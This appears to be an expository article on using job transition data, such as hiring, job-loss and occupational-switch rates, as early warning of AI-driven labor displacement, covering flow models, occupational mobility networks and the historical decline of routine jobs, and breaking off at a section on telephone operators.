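# Job transition data as an early warning of AI labor displacement

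## What job transitions are and why they might warn of displacement

Job transition data are records of people moving between employers, between occupations, and between work, unemployment and inactivity. Governments collect them through household surveys and tax and benefit records, and payroll companies and career websites also hold large collections. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have been asking whether these records could show artificial intelligence displacing workers before the unemployment rate does.

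Displacement means the loss of work or job openings because a technology now does the tasks. An insurer that installs a chatbot displaces workers if it lays off half its call center, but also if it keeps everyone and stops hiring.

Job transitions might give early warning of displacement because a steady unemployment rate changes only when people start entering or leaving unemployment at a different pace. Some flow of people must therefore change no later than the rate does. The warning may still be of little use, because the flow may change only days earlier, or the change may appear in a dataset that isn't published for half a year. Transitions are also worth watching because many of the people whom a technology pushes out of a job may never officially become unemployed.

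### What the unemployment rate counts

The American unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Under the rules in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they have no job, are available to start one, and have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks (people awaiting recall from a temporary layoff need not have looked). Everyone else is outside the labor force. The rate is the percentage of the labor force that is unemployed.

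If a claims clerk loses a full-time job to software and picks up two shifts a week in a shop, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the clerk as employed. If the clerk instead enrolls in a nursing course and sends out no applications, the Bureau counts the clerk as outside the labor force, because it treats attending a course as a passive method of search. It also counts a clerk who gives up looking as outside the labor force. The Bureau keeps separate counts of people who want a job and have looked within the past year but not the past month, and it labels some of them "discouraged", such as those who believe there is no work in their line. The headline unemployment rate leaves these people out. It also leaves out the graduate who would have been the next clerk, unless that graduate is out of work and actively looking.

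The unemployment rate can fall while the job market gets worse, so it is limited evidence on its own. In November 2026, American employers cut 6,000 jobs, where analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force had shrunk by about 178,000 people. Nothing in these figures points to AI, and one economist Rainey quoted read them as a sign of an economy at or near full employment.

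The unemployment rate misses people who leave the labor force, but as of 2025 there was little sign that AI was driving workers out. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, tracked the share of workers who had left the labor force a year later. That share was lowest among workers in the occupations AI could affect most, and had been roughly flat since 2022.

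### The moves

Economists sort transitions by a person's employment status before and after. The *job-finding rate* is the share of unemployed people who have a job a month later, and the *job-loss rate* is the share of employed people who are unemployed a month later. An *exit from the labor force* is a move from work or unemployment to neither working nor looking for work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) split American workers into four groups by how much of their work AI could do. Between 2012 and May 2026, the average monthly job-finding rate was 24 to 28 percent, depending on the group, and the average job-loss rate was 0.8 to 2 percent.

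In a *job-to-job move*, a person changes employers with no unemployment in between. About 2 to 3 percent of employed people do this each month. Each move adds a resignation and a hire at the same time, so it doesn't show up in the net count of jobs, as the Roosevelt Institute's *What the Resurgence in Employer-to-Employer Transitions Tells Us about Today’s Labor Market* (2021) points out. The move usually leaves a vacancy at the former employer, which may fill it by hiring from a third firm. That firm then has a vacancy too, and this "vacancy chain" continues until an employer hires someone who had no job.

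The chain matters for displacement because a firm can break it without dismissing anyone. If an analyst leaves a bank for a rival, the bank might use software to do the work instead of hiring a replacement. The person who would have taken the job then stays where they are, so their current job doesn't open up, and an unemployed person three links further down the chain isn't hired.

An *occupational switch* is a change of occupation, with or without a change of employer. An *activity switch* is a change in a worker's main duties while staying with the same employer. Ahn and Carollo find that about 1.1 percent of workers report an activity switch each month. An activity switch may be the earliest effect of a new technology on a job, or the reason the job survives.

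A job transition can leave a worker better or worse off. For example, clerks who become analysts and clerks who become cleaners both switch occupation. Job-to-job moves also fall in recessions and rise in recoveries, with or without a new technology, so a drop in them could have many causes.

### Layoffs and missing hires

Official statistics on displacement cover layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) covers workers aged 20 and over who lost or left a job they had held for at least three years because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position. This is a sensible way to study hardship among established workers (17 percent of the men and about 14 percent of the women had left the labor force by the time of the survey), but it leaves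 out anyone who was never hired.

Some of the newer warning systems also miss graduates who have never had a job. California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*, a tracker from the state's employment department, scores each person who claims unemployment benefits by how much of their previous occupation AI could do. These graduates have no previous occupation to score and generally can't claim benefits.

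Displacement can also happen without layoffs, when employers hire fewer people. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* describes roles that employers never opened, departing workers they never replaced, and junior positions they dropped from hiring plans. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the policy group RAISE US made a similar argument. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report estimated a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs and concluded that employers were failing to hire people, not laying them off.

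The title of Levanon's piece gives a figure twice as large as the November report's. Missing hires are the difference between actual hiring and a guess at what hiring would have been. Levanon extends the steady 1.9 percent annual growth of 2015 to 2019 up to the present, while the November report extends the path of 2005 to 2019, which includes a deep recession. The two may not cover exactly the same jobs either. Both figures could be right about the direction and badly wrong about the size. The November report's researchers warn that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring may account for some of the missing hires.

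Transition records are firmer evidence because they count the people who did move. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that the occupations most exposed to AI made up 16.4 percent of young workers' employment in November 2022 and 15.5 percent in September 2025. Over the same period, they found no increase in young people moving from those occupations into unemployment, so the decline came without a rise in layoffs. The effect on the national unemployment rate was small because workers aged 20 to 24 are only about 9 percent of the labor force.

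### A transition matrix

Looking only at the people leaving an occupation makes a decline of this kind easy to miss. The standard tool for tracking both departures and arrivals is a transition matrix, a table that shows the share of people in each starting occupation or status (row) who end up in each other one (column).

The table compares two years in an invented town. Each year starts with 1,000 clerks, 1,000 analysts and 1,000 care workers, all of whom also have work at the end of the year. An arrow marks the change from an ordinary year to one in which employers recruit fewer clerks because they have bought software that drafts letters and fills in forms.

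| Job at the start of the year | Clerk at the end | Analyst at the end | Care worker at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Analyst | 6% → 2% | 90% → 94% | 4% |
| Care worker | 14% → 6% | 4% | 82% → 90% |
| People in the job at the end | 1,000 → 880 | 1,000 → 1,040 | 1,000 → 1,080 |

In the ordinary year, 200 clerks leave, 60 to become analysts and 140 to become care workers, and 200 people move from those jobs to replace them. In the software year, 200 clerks again leave for the same jobs in the same proportions, but only 80 people replace them, 20 of them analysts and 60 care workers. The town ends the year with 12 percent fewer clerks and no unemployment.

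The clerks' row is the same in both years, so a study of where clerks go would find no change. The whole decline is in the clerks' column, which shows who becomes a clerk. If the new rates hold for another year, about 790 clerks remain, and the number leaving drops to 176 because there are fewer clerks to leave. An official who watched only departures would think that things were getting better. Across the whole town, occupational switches fall from 480 to 360 in the first software year, so the labor market looks calmer too. Economists call a market with little hiring and few layoffs "low-hire, low-fire."

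The care workers in the example are also worse off, although software does none of their work. One way out of care work has become harder to take, and more people now compete for care jobs. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), notes more generally that moves between occupations can spread AI's effects to closely connected jobs.

A real matrix needs more rows, especially for the unemployed and people outside the labor force, since many new clerks come straight from school. The matrix also doesn't show what caused a change. If care homes had raised wages and kept more of their staff, the clerks' column might have shrunk just as much.

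It is fair to ask whether the town has a problem, since the 120 people who would have become clerks are all still working. This is roughly why economists at the AI company Anthropic chose to watch unemployment first in a March 2026 study. An unemployed person wants a job and has not found one, whereas a fall in openings for one role may come with a rise in openings for a related one. I think this is a good reason for governments to care most about unemployment in the end, but a weaker reason to rely on it for early warning. The same study notes that slower hiring of young people may never appear as unemployment, because many new entrants have no previous occupation on record and may leave the labor force instead.

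### Exposure, adoption and displacement

To connect any of these moves to AI, researchers need to know which jobs AI could affect or is already used in. *AI exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Ahn and Carollo use scores from OpenAI that rate a task as exposed if a language model, with suitable software around it, could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. They chose the version in which GPT-4, itself a language model, did the rating. *AI adoption* is actual use of AI by employers or workers.

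Exposure to AI and adoption of it can differ widely. Anthropic's study found that language models could in principle speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while people were using its model Claude for 33 percent. Authorizing drug refills for pharmacies is rated fully exposed, but the researchers never saw Claude used for it. In Ahn and Carollo's classification, hospital nurses have high exposure and low adoption, and the reverse is true of electrical power-line installers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers about the tasks they use AI for, and found that exposure scores only partly explained their answers.

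Neither exposure nor adoption shows who has lost work. An exposed task may become cheaper, and customers may then buy so much more of it that firms need more people; del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether exposure helps or harms workers. Ahn and Carollo measure adoption by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. They note that a firm may hire software engineers to build a chatbot that replaces its customer service staff, so the hiring and the job losses can be in different occupations. For this reason they assign adoption to whole industries instead of occupations. Their measure also counts some irrelevant advertisements, such as those that mention AI only to say that the employer may use it to sift applications.

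Researchers can compare hiring in occupations highly exposed to AI with hiring in other occupations. If hiring falls in the exposed occupations but holds up in the others, that is evidence of displacement, though its strength depends on how else the two groups differ.

### Three tests for a warning signal

A source of transition data has to answer three questions before a government can rely on it as an early warning.

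1. Does it move earlier than the unemployment rate?
2. Is it published earlier?
3. Can it single out AI as the cause?

To be useful as an early warning, job transition data must at least change early, and it is uncertain whether they will. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring less, inflows and job-finding rates should fall well before layoffs rise. If employers respond with sudden mass dismissals, there might be very little warning. Small monthly changes are also easy to mistake for a signal, and Anthropic's researchers caution that surveys may measure job transitions less accurately than other things.

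Some otherwise excellent sources are published too late to give early warning. The government releases the unemployment rate early in the following month. The Census Bureau's linked records of workers and employers can follow a person from one firm to the next, but they arrive four to six months late, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. If a change began in these records three months before the unemployment rate moved, but the records were published five months late, the change would become known only after the new rate had been released. Lead time is therefore best counted from each series' release dates.

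Singling out AI is the hardest of the three. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other ways in which exposed occupations may differ from the rest, including how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily the work can be done remotely, how much tariffs matter, and how much the occupation relies on immigrants. Any of these could affect the same trends. Asking companies does not help much either, since a chief executive can look better attributing a hiring freeze to AI than to past over-hiring.

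Interest rates are the alternative to AI that researchers have argued for most strongly as an explanation. A 2026 Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, estimated that monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025, but found no evidence that it explained the rapid drop in hiring at the firms most exposed to AI. If high interest rates are holding back the hiring of clerks, lower rates should bring much of it back, but they probably won't if software now does the work.

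## Models of how worker flows turn into unemployment

The amount of warning a flow can give depends on how long the unemployment rate takes to catch up with it. The simplest model economists use to estimate this lag needs only the job-loss rate and the job-finding rate. For American workers, it gives a lag of about three months, which is discouragingly short.

### Two flows and one rate

Picture 1,000 people who are all either working or looking for work, and suppose that nobody joins or leaves the group. Call the job-loss rate s, the job-finding rate f, and the unemployed share of the group u. Each month a share s(1 − u) of the group loses a job and a share fu finds one. Unemployment stops changing when the two are equal:

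s(1 − u) = fu, which gives u = s / (s + f)

In Ahn and Carollo's averages for 2012 to 2026, 0.7 percent of employed workers with above-average AI exposure and adoption lost their jobs each month, and 22.9 percent of the unemployed in that group found work. The formula then gives an unemployment rate of 0.7 / 23.6, or about 3.0 percent. That is 30 of the 1,000 people, with about seven joining them and seven leaving every month. The group's measured unemployment rate was higher, at 3.4 percent. Ahn and Carollo attribute the gap to measurement error in the flows. The gap is stable outside the pandemic, so it matters more for the level of unemployment than for changes in it.

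If employers hire less and f falls to 20 percent while s stays the same, the formula gives a new unemployment rate of about 3.4 percent. Unemployment rises to that rate gradually. In the first month, six of the 30 unemployed people find work instead of seven, so the number of unemployed rises by about one. Each month, the remaining gap to 3.4 percent shrinks by a fraction s + f, here 20.7 percent. Half the gap is gone after three months and three-quarters after six.

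The job-finding rate and unemployment start moving in the same month. In a sudden drop, the job-finding rate falls by its full three points that month, while unemployment rises by less than a tenth of a point. If the job-finding rate instead falls gradually over two years, unemployment lags it by a few months throughout.

An official would need much of that short lead to tell the fall apart from noise. Ahn and Carollo's regressions on job finding since 2023 use about 44,000 monthly observations of unemployed people, or roughly a thousand a month. Perhaps 200 of those belong to the group in the example. In a sample of 200, a true rate of 22.9 percent will quite often be measured as 20 or 26 percent by chance. Averaging over more months reduces the noise but uses up the lead. Ahn and Carollo chart their rates as 12-month moving averages. Six months after a sudden fall, an average of the latest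 12 months would show only half of it, and unemployment would already have made three-quarters of its move.

Layoff rates give no earlier warning than hiring rates. A rise in the job-loss rate from 0.7 to 0.8 percent would also take unemployment to 3.4 percent, at about the same speed. That speed depends on how quickly people move through unemployment, which in the United States is fast. In a country where 5 percent of the unemployed found work each month and 0.5 percent of the employed lost it, unemployment would take about a year to make half the adjustment, and the job-finding rate would be a much better early signal.

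In the past, the job-finding rate has mattered more than the rate at which people leave employment. Shimer (2012), in *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment*, estimated that the two accounted for three-quarters and one-quarter, respectively, of the fluctuations in American unemployment since 1948. Other economists think this gives layoffs too little weight, since layoffs clearly rise in recessions. Shimer's estimate describes business cycles, and a technology that let firms close whole departments could affect unemployment differently.

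### People who leave the labor force

Earlier warning has to come from transitions that bypass unemployment, and the two-state model omits all of them. The most obvious is exit from the labor force.

In the earlier case, job finding falls from 22.9 to 20 percent. If an extra 2.9 percent of the unemployed also give up looking each month, the same share leaves unemployment as before, but fewer leave it for a job. The unemployment rate stays at 3.0 percent while the labor force shrinks by about 1 percent a year, a serious loss that would not show up in the headline rate at all.

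Shimer found that movements in and out of the labor force did not explain the historical pattern, so leaving them out of a model may do little harm in an ordinary recession. It could do more harm if AI mainly closes off entry-level jobs. Exits are also hard to study. Ahn and Carollo exclude them from their main analysis because many people outside the labor force have no recorded occupation, so the researchers would have to guess those people's exposure to AI.

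### Employment in one occupation

Hiring can also fall for years without anyone becoming unemployed. For a single occupation, the accounting is:

next month's employment = this month's employment − leavers + hires

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, and 2 percent leave each month because they retire, change occupation or lose their jobs. Employers normally hire two people a month to replace them. If software lets employers cut hiring by a quarter, to 1.5 a month, employment falls to 99.5 after one month and 94.6 after a year, a drop of about 5 percent with no increase in layoffs. The decline slows because fewer people leave as the occupation shrinks, and employment levels off at 75 workers, when departures equal hires.

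The table sets this example beside the earlier one, in which the job-finding rate fell to 20 percent.

| Months after the change | Unemployment rate when job finding falls | Employment in the occupation when hiring falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.97% | 100 |
| 1 | 3.05% | 99.5 |
| 3 | 3.17% | 98.5 |
| 6 | 3.28% | 97.1 |
| 12 | 3.36% | 94.6 |
| 36 | 3.38% | 87.1 |

Hires into the occupation fall by a quarter in the first month. Unemployment gets halfway to its new level in three months, while employment in the occupation takes nearly three years. Hiring data could therefore show a change long before the occupation's employment looks unusual, and longer still before national unemployment responds. The workers whom Ahn and Carollo class as most exposed, with at least three-quarters of their tasks open to AI, are 4 percent of the labor force. If employment in a group of that size fell by 5 percent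 and everyone who missed out on a job stayed unemployed, the national rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

People tend to stay in their jobs when jobs are scarce, so a drop in hires may mean only that fewer people left and needed replacing. If the share of workers leaving an occupation each month falls from 2 to 1.5 percent while hiring falls by a quarter, the occupation doesn't shrink. Hires are therefore hard to interpret without a count of leavers for the same occupation.

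Second, natural turnover limits how fast an employer can shrink without layoffs. If 2 percent of workers leave each month and the employer hires no one, employment falls by about 22 percent in a year. An employer that wants to cut more than that in a year has to lay people off, which immediately raises the job-loss rate.

### Why job-to-job moves can go either way

Job-to-job moves also bypass unemployment, so they might give an early signal of displacement, but displacement could raise or lower them.

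Workers change jobs when they are looking and an employer makes them an acceptable offer. Workers who expect software to take over their jobs may start looking sooner, which raises the number of moves. Other employers in the same line of work may have bought the same software and stopped recruiting, which lowers the number of moves. If 10 percent of an occupation's workers are looking in a given month and one in five of them moves, the monthly rate is 2 percent. If the share looking rises to 12 percent and the chance of success falls to one in six, the rate is still 2 percent, although workers are more worried and have a harder time finding another job.

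Ahn and Carollo found that job-to-job moves fell most among the workers with the highest exposure, which fits either a shortage of offers or firms keeping their staff and giving them new duties. The total number of moves can't separate these explanations, but a transition matrix can help. If workers are fleeing an occupation, moves out of it should rise while moves into it fall. If offers have dried up across the economy, moves should fall in every direction. Pay data can also help, because people who leave out of fear are more likely to accept a pay cut than people hired away by a rival.

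### A network of occupations

None of the models so far shows where displaced workers go, which is a common weakness. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues note in their review that most theories of technology and work compare the economy before and after a change, and handle the costly period in between poorly. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier model that simulates that period directly.

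The preprint *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) builds its model on a network of 464 American occupations. It uses survey records from 2010 to 2017 to count where people went when they changed occupation. If 200 people left dispatching and 30 of them went into customer service, the link from dispatching to customer service would be 30 / 200, or 0.15. Many people who change jobs stay in the same occupation, so the model gives job changers a fixed 55 percent chance of staying and divides the other 45 percent in proportion to the links. The result is a transition matrix for people who are changing jobs.

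The simulation then runs in rounds, each lasting a little under seven weeks in the preprint.

1. In every occupation, employers dismiss some workers and open some vacancies at random.
2. Each occupation also has a target number of jobs. If it has too many jobs, employers dismiss extra workers, and if it has too few, they open extra vacancies.
3. Each unemployed person sends one application. The chance that it goes to a given occupation is proportional to the strength of the link multiplied by the number of vacancies there, so a strong link to an occupation with no openings is worthless.
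4. Each vacancy goes to one of its applicants at random. A vacancy with no applicants stays open until the next round.

The model represents automation by changing the targets. The main scenario uses estimates by Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the probability that computers could take over each occupation. Experts judged 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended their judgments to the rest. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat each probability as the share of an occupation's hours that machines take over, a simplification they acknowledge. They assume that everyone works a shorter week, so that the total number of jobs stays the same.

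For example, suppose two occupations have 100 workers each, and machines take over 80 percent of the hours in the first and 20 percent in the second. On the old working week, the remaining hours would be enough for 20 people in the first occupation and 80 in the second. If all 200 workers share those hours equally, the first occupation has 40 jobs and the second has 160, so 60 people have to move from the first to the second. The simulation spreads this change over 30 years, with most of it in about ten of them.

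The total number of jobs in the model never changes, so any extra unemployment comes from workers and vacancies being in different occupations. Unemployment starts at 5.3 percent and peaks at 6.7 percent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also ran a version in which anyone can move to any occupation equally easily, where unemployment starts at 4.1 percent and peaks at 4.7 percent. The limits on movement therefore more than double the rise. The share of people out of work for more than 27 weeks rises from about 2.1 to 2.6 percent with these limits and hardly changes without them.

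Dispatchers and pharmacy aides have about the same probability of automation, 0.72, but in the simulation dispatchers' long-term unemployment rate rises by 21 percent of its starting level, while pharmacy aides' falls by 17 percent because they can move fairly easily into growing occupations. Little of childcare workers' and electricians' work is automated, but their long-term unemployment rises because people from automated occupations apply for the same jobs.

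Spillovers of this kind also hurt workers in unexposed occupations, so comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones understates the damage from AI. A monitor that tracked only the most exposed occupations would miss the harm to childcare workers.

The result depends heavily on how uneven the shock is. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran a second scenario using scores for how well machine learning suits each occupation. Those scores vary much less across occupations than the automation levels in the first scenario, and total unemployment barely moved. In the first scenario, nearby occupations also tend to have similar automation levels, so a displaced worker's usual alternatives shrink at the same time. When the researchers shuffled the automation levels among occupations, the results supported the idea that this clustering caused the rise in unemployment. Whether AI will be an uneven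 shock or a broad one is therefore among the most important things to find out, and the model can't answer that question.

### How far to trust the network

Some of the model's assumptions are ordinary simplifications: workers can move anywhere in the country, wages never adjust, and total demand for labor is constant. The researchers set the parameters to match the relation between vacancies and unemployment from 2008 to 2018, not to fit a past wave of automation, and they warn that the exact numbers change with the parameters. Given these limits, the contrast between dispatchers and pharmacy aides is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

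The bigger problem for early warning is that everyone in the model who changes jobs passes through unemployment. The model leaves out direct job-to-job moves and exits from the labor force, the transitions most likely to provide warning far in advance. It can help identify which occupations to watch, but not how early the signs would appear.

The links also stay fixed at their 2010 to 2017 values. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Automation Will Set Occupational Mobility Free*, argue that automation changes the structure of the network itself. For example, if a language model handles the specialist drafting that used to keep office clerks out of paralegal work, the weak link between those occupations could become strong. A link could also break if the junior job that people used as a stepping stone disappears. Either change would make the simulated unemployment wrong. It would also be useful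 evidence, and a matrix from before 2022 gives a baseline for detecting it.

A separate map of occupations also shows uneven connections, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to one survey. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, worked with the recruitment software company Eightfold.ai and Oxford researchers on *Who moves and who stays?* (2021). The study used more than 100 million American CVs to group 674 occupations into 28 communities within which people move more easily. Over half of the occupations fell into one large business and management community. Many of the other communities were small, and doctors were especially isolated. Writing and reporting formed its own community, which was among the most suited to machine learning. People in it might have fewer jobs to move to than office managers do. The CVs underrepresent the large community, which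 held 58 percent of workers in the sample but about 75 percent in the country.

### Moves that workers could make

A network of past job moves can't show routes that workers haven't yet had reason to take. An alternative is to measure how similar the skills in two jobs are. Dawson, Williams and Rizoiu (2021) did this in *Skill-driven recommendations for job transition pathways*, using 8 million Australian job advertisements from 2012 to 2020.

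They first measured how much each skill matters in each advertisement, giving less weight to skills that appear everywhere. Two skills count as similar if they tend to matter in the same advertisements. If 100 advertisements rely on one skill, 50 rely on another and 40 rely on both, the similarity is 40 divided by the larger count, 100, which gives 0.4. The similarity of two occupations is the average similarity across all pairs of their skills, with more weight on the important ones.

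Skill similarity between two jobs is the same in both directions, but the likelihood of moving between them is not. In the finished model, a finance manager is more likely to become an accounting clerk than the reverse. To capture this, Dawson and colleagues combined skill similarity with pay, education, experience and other data. They trained a machine-learning model on 2,999 real job changes from an Australian household survey and an equal number of fake ones, which paired the same starting jobs with random destinations. The model distinguished real from fake changes with 76 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent using skill similarity alone and 74 percent using only the other data.

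A better baseline than the 50 percent expected from guessing is about 67 percent. A third of the real changes were to another job in the same occupation, so a rule that accepted only those would get a third of the real changes right and nearly all of the fakes. When Dawson and colleagues excluded same-occupation moves, the difference in skill similarity between real and random moves shrank from 0.42 to 0.14 standard deviations. Skills help predict where people go, but the effect is modest when they change occupation.

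The model also estimates whether a move to another job is plausible, not whether a worker is about to lose a job. Dawson and colleagues suggest, for example, that a sheet-metal worker at high risk of automation could become an industrial designer, because the advertised skills are similar. That may be good advice for some people, but it isn't evidence that many make the move. Recommending similar jobs may also not be enough for workers in poorly connected occupations. In Dworkin's *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs* (2019), the best recommendations for truck drivers put only 26 percent of the weight on similarity, and the rest on safety from automation and job growth.

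Dawson and colleagues also built what they call an early warning indicator. For each year from 2013 to 2019, they listed the 100 skills closest to a core set of skills such as machine learning and data mining, then measured how similar each of 19 Australian industries was to that list. Similarity rose in every industry and grew fastest in retail, by 407 percent. Finance and telecommunications scored high. Dawson and colleagues reason that firms need people with AI skills before they can use AI widely, so demand for those skills should rise before jobs disappear.

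This is better described as a measure of AI adoption than as a warning of displacement. Dawson and colleagues did not compare the scores with later job losses, so the lead time is unknown. They link the jump in retail to Amazon's Australian launch in 2017, after which the company hired thousands of people. The indicator may also work less well for today's AI than for the systems of the 2010s. A company then might have needed data scientists to automate its customer service, but one that now subscribes to a chatbot may never advertise for AI skills.

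## What past automation did to job transitions

The models of worker flows imply that an occupation can shrink for years while unemployment hardly changes, because employers hire fewer people. Records from several earlier waves of automation are good enough to check this. In the largest, the decline of routine work in the United States, fewer people moved into routine jobs, and changes in job loss explain almost none of the decline. Other cases went differently. When an American city switched to dial telephones, for example, most of its young operators' jobs disappeared at once. In all of these cases, displacement is much easier to see in hindsight than it would have been for an official watching job transitions at the time.

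### Routine jobs in the United States

Economists call a job routine if someone can do it by following well-defined instructions. Most factory, construction and transport jobs are routine, and so are most sales and office jobs. The share of Americans aged 16 to 75 in routine jobs peaked at 36.1 percent just before 1980 and fell to 27.0 percent by the end of 2012. Manual routine jobs began to decline around 1980, and routine sales and office jobs around 1990.

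Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, worked out which moves produced this fall of about nine points. They used the Current Population Survey, which interviews people at the same address for four consecutive months, and matched about 70 percent of households from one month to the next. They sorted people into ten groups: those working in one of four kinds of occupation, those unemployed after a job in one of the four, the unemployed with no recorded occupation, and everyone outside the labor force. For each month from January 1976 to December 2012, they calculated a transition matrix, which gives the share of each group that moved to each of the others.

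A small change in a transition rate can matter as much as a large one if it applies to many more people, so the size of the change alone doesn't show its effect on hiring. Of every 1,000 adults, roughly 300 were outside the labor force and 14 were unemployed and had last worked in a manual routine job. Between the late 1970s and 2009–2012, the share of the 300 who took a manual routine job each month fell from 1.18 to 0.80 percent, or from about 3.5 people to 2.4. Among the 14, it fell from 23.1 to 13.9 percent, or from about 3.2 people to 1.9. Each drop reduced monthly hiring into manual routine jobs by a little over one person per 1,000 adults, although the first was less than half a percentage point and the second was more than nine.

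Cortes and colleagues therefore ran counterfactuals, which are calculations of what would have happened if one thing had stayed the same:

1. They averaged each transition rate over each recession and each expansion.
2. They started from the population of 1976 and applied the rates month by month. This reproduced the actual path of routine employment closely.
3. They ran the calculation again with one set of rates fixed at its level from before the decline, and adjusted the share of people who stay put so that each row still added up to 100 percent.
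4. They compared the two results. The part of the decline that disappears is the contribution of the rates they had fixed.

For example, holding constant the rates at which unemployed people moved into routine jobs leaves routine employment at 30.3 percent of adults at the end of 2012, instead of 27.0. That removes 3.4 points of the 9.2-point decline, or 37 percent. The table gives the results for the three changes that mattered most. The rates interact, so the rows don't sum exactly.

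| Rates held at their old level | Share of the decline to early 2007 that disappears | Share of the decline to the end of 2012 that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment to a routine job | 17% | 37% |
| Outside the labor force to a routine job | 5% | 29% |
| Routine job to outside the labor force | 12% | 0% |
| All of these together | 34% | 64% |

Routine workers lost jobs throughout the period, but the same test showed that changes in how often they moved into unemployment explain almost none of the decline.

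The method can't test the role of direct moves between occupations over the whole period. Before 1994, interviewers asked about occupation afresh each month, so small differences in the answers produced many false job changes. For the years after 2001, Cortes and colleagues could hold these moves at their 1994–2001 rates, which removed 12 percent of the decline to 2012. The method also shows only which transitions account for the decline, not why an unemployed machinist, for example, stopped finding factory work.

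Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because the population became older and better educated. To allow for this, the researchers split people into 144 groups by age, sex, education, race and marital status and held the rates fixed within each group. With this adjustment, the three changes together explained 50 percent of the decline instead of 64 percent. Most of the effect came from people aged 16 to 34, whose chances of entering routine work fell much more than other people's.

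This fairly technical adjustment also changes which flow appears to have moved first. Before 2007, fewer moves from unemployment contribute the most in the table but nothing in the version with 144 groups, where exits from the labor force contribute 27 percent and fewer entries from outside it contribute 18 percent. The only result that holds in both versions is that job loss played a negligible role.

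Many people who would once have been hired into routine jobs ended up without work. In *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2016) found that 61 percent of men in their twenties with only a high school diploma had a manual routine job in 1979, compared with 35 percent in 2014. Over the same period, the share of these men without a job rose by 17 percentage points, and the share in low-paid service work rose by 8.

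### What an observer could have seen

The same rates look much less dramatic in the order an official would have seen them. The table gives monthly averages for each economic expansion.

| Expansion | Unemployed manual routine workers returning to such a job | Unemployed routine sales and office workers returning to such a job | Manual routine workers leaving the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 23.1% | n/a | 2.3% |
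| 1982–1990 | 20.8% | 15.8% | 2.2% |
| 1991–2001 | 22.1% | 15.6% | 2.3% |
| 2001–2007 | 21.5% | 13.5% | 2.5% |
| 2009–2012 | 13.9% | 7.9% | 2.5% |

By early 2007, routine manual employment had fallen from 20.2 to 14.9 percent of adults, about two-thirds of its total decline. Yet the rate at which unemployed manual workers returned to routine manual jobs was less than two percentage points lower than in the 1970s, and had partly recovered in the 1990s. An official would have learned more by counting the jobs than by watching this rate. The rate fell sharply only after the recession of 2007–2009, when unemployment was already high.

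Recessions also hide trends of this kind. Job finding falls in every recession and recovers afterwards, so a fair comparison is between one expansion and the next, which may be years away. Changes in the survey would have made the trends even harder to detect. New occupation codes in 1983 reclassified some workers from non-routine to routine office jobs, and the 1994 redesign abruptly lowered the measured rate of occupational switching.

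No one was sorting jobs into routine and non-routine work when manual routine jobs began to decline. That division comes from research that the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane published in 2003, more than 20 years later.

Before 2007, unemployed routine workers were finding work within a year about as often as in earlier years, but less often in their old kind of job. An overall job-finding rate would have shown nothing wrong, while one that separated returns to the old occupation from switches to a new one would have shown a slow change. Manual workers were moving into low-paid service work and into office and sales jobs, which were themselves declining or about to decline. Office workers did better, and more of them moved up into jobs such as manager and financial analyst, even after 2009, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, an economics website. After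 2009, unemployed routine workers also became less likely to find any job.

Even the sharp fall after 2009 is hard to attribute to technology. The monthly rate of return fell by about nine percentage points for manual routine workers and eight for routine sales and office workers, against about three in non-routine occupations. But manual routine workers include construction workers, and the recession followed a collapse in house building, which may explain part of the gap. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu built a model of the economy to estimate the effect of automation by itself, and found that automation accounted for a relatively small part of the shift from routine jobs into service work and joblessness. Researchers now compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI in the same way, and those comparisons can also be distorted by other shocks that affect one group more than the other.

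### Telephone operators

The cause is much clearer in the case of telephone operators. In 1920, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women did this job. AT&T, which ran most of the network, hired almost exclusively from this group. Between 1920 and 1940, the company replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of the American network.

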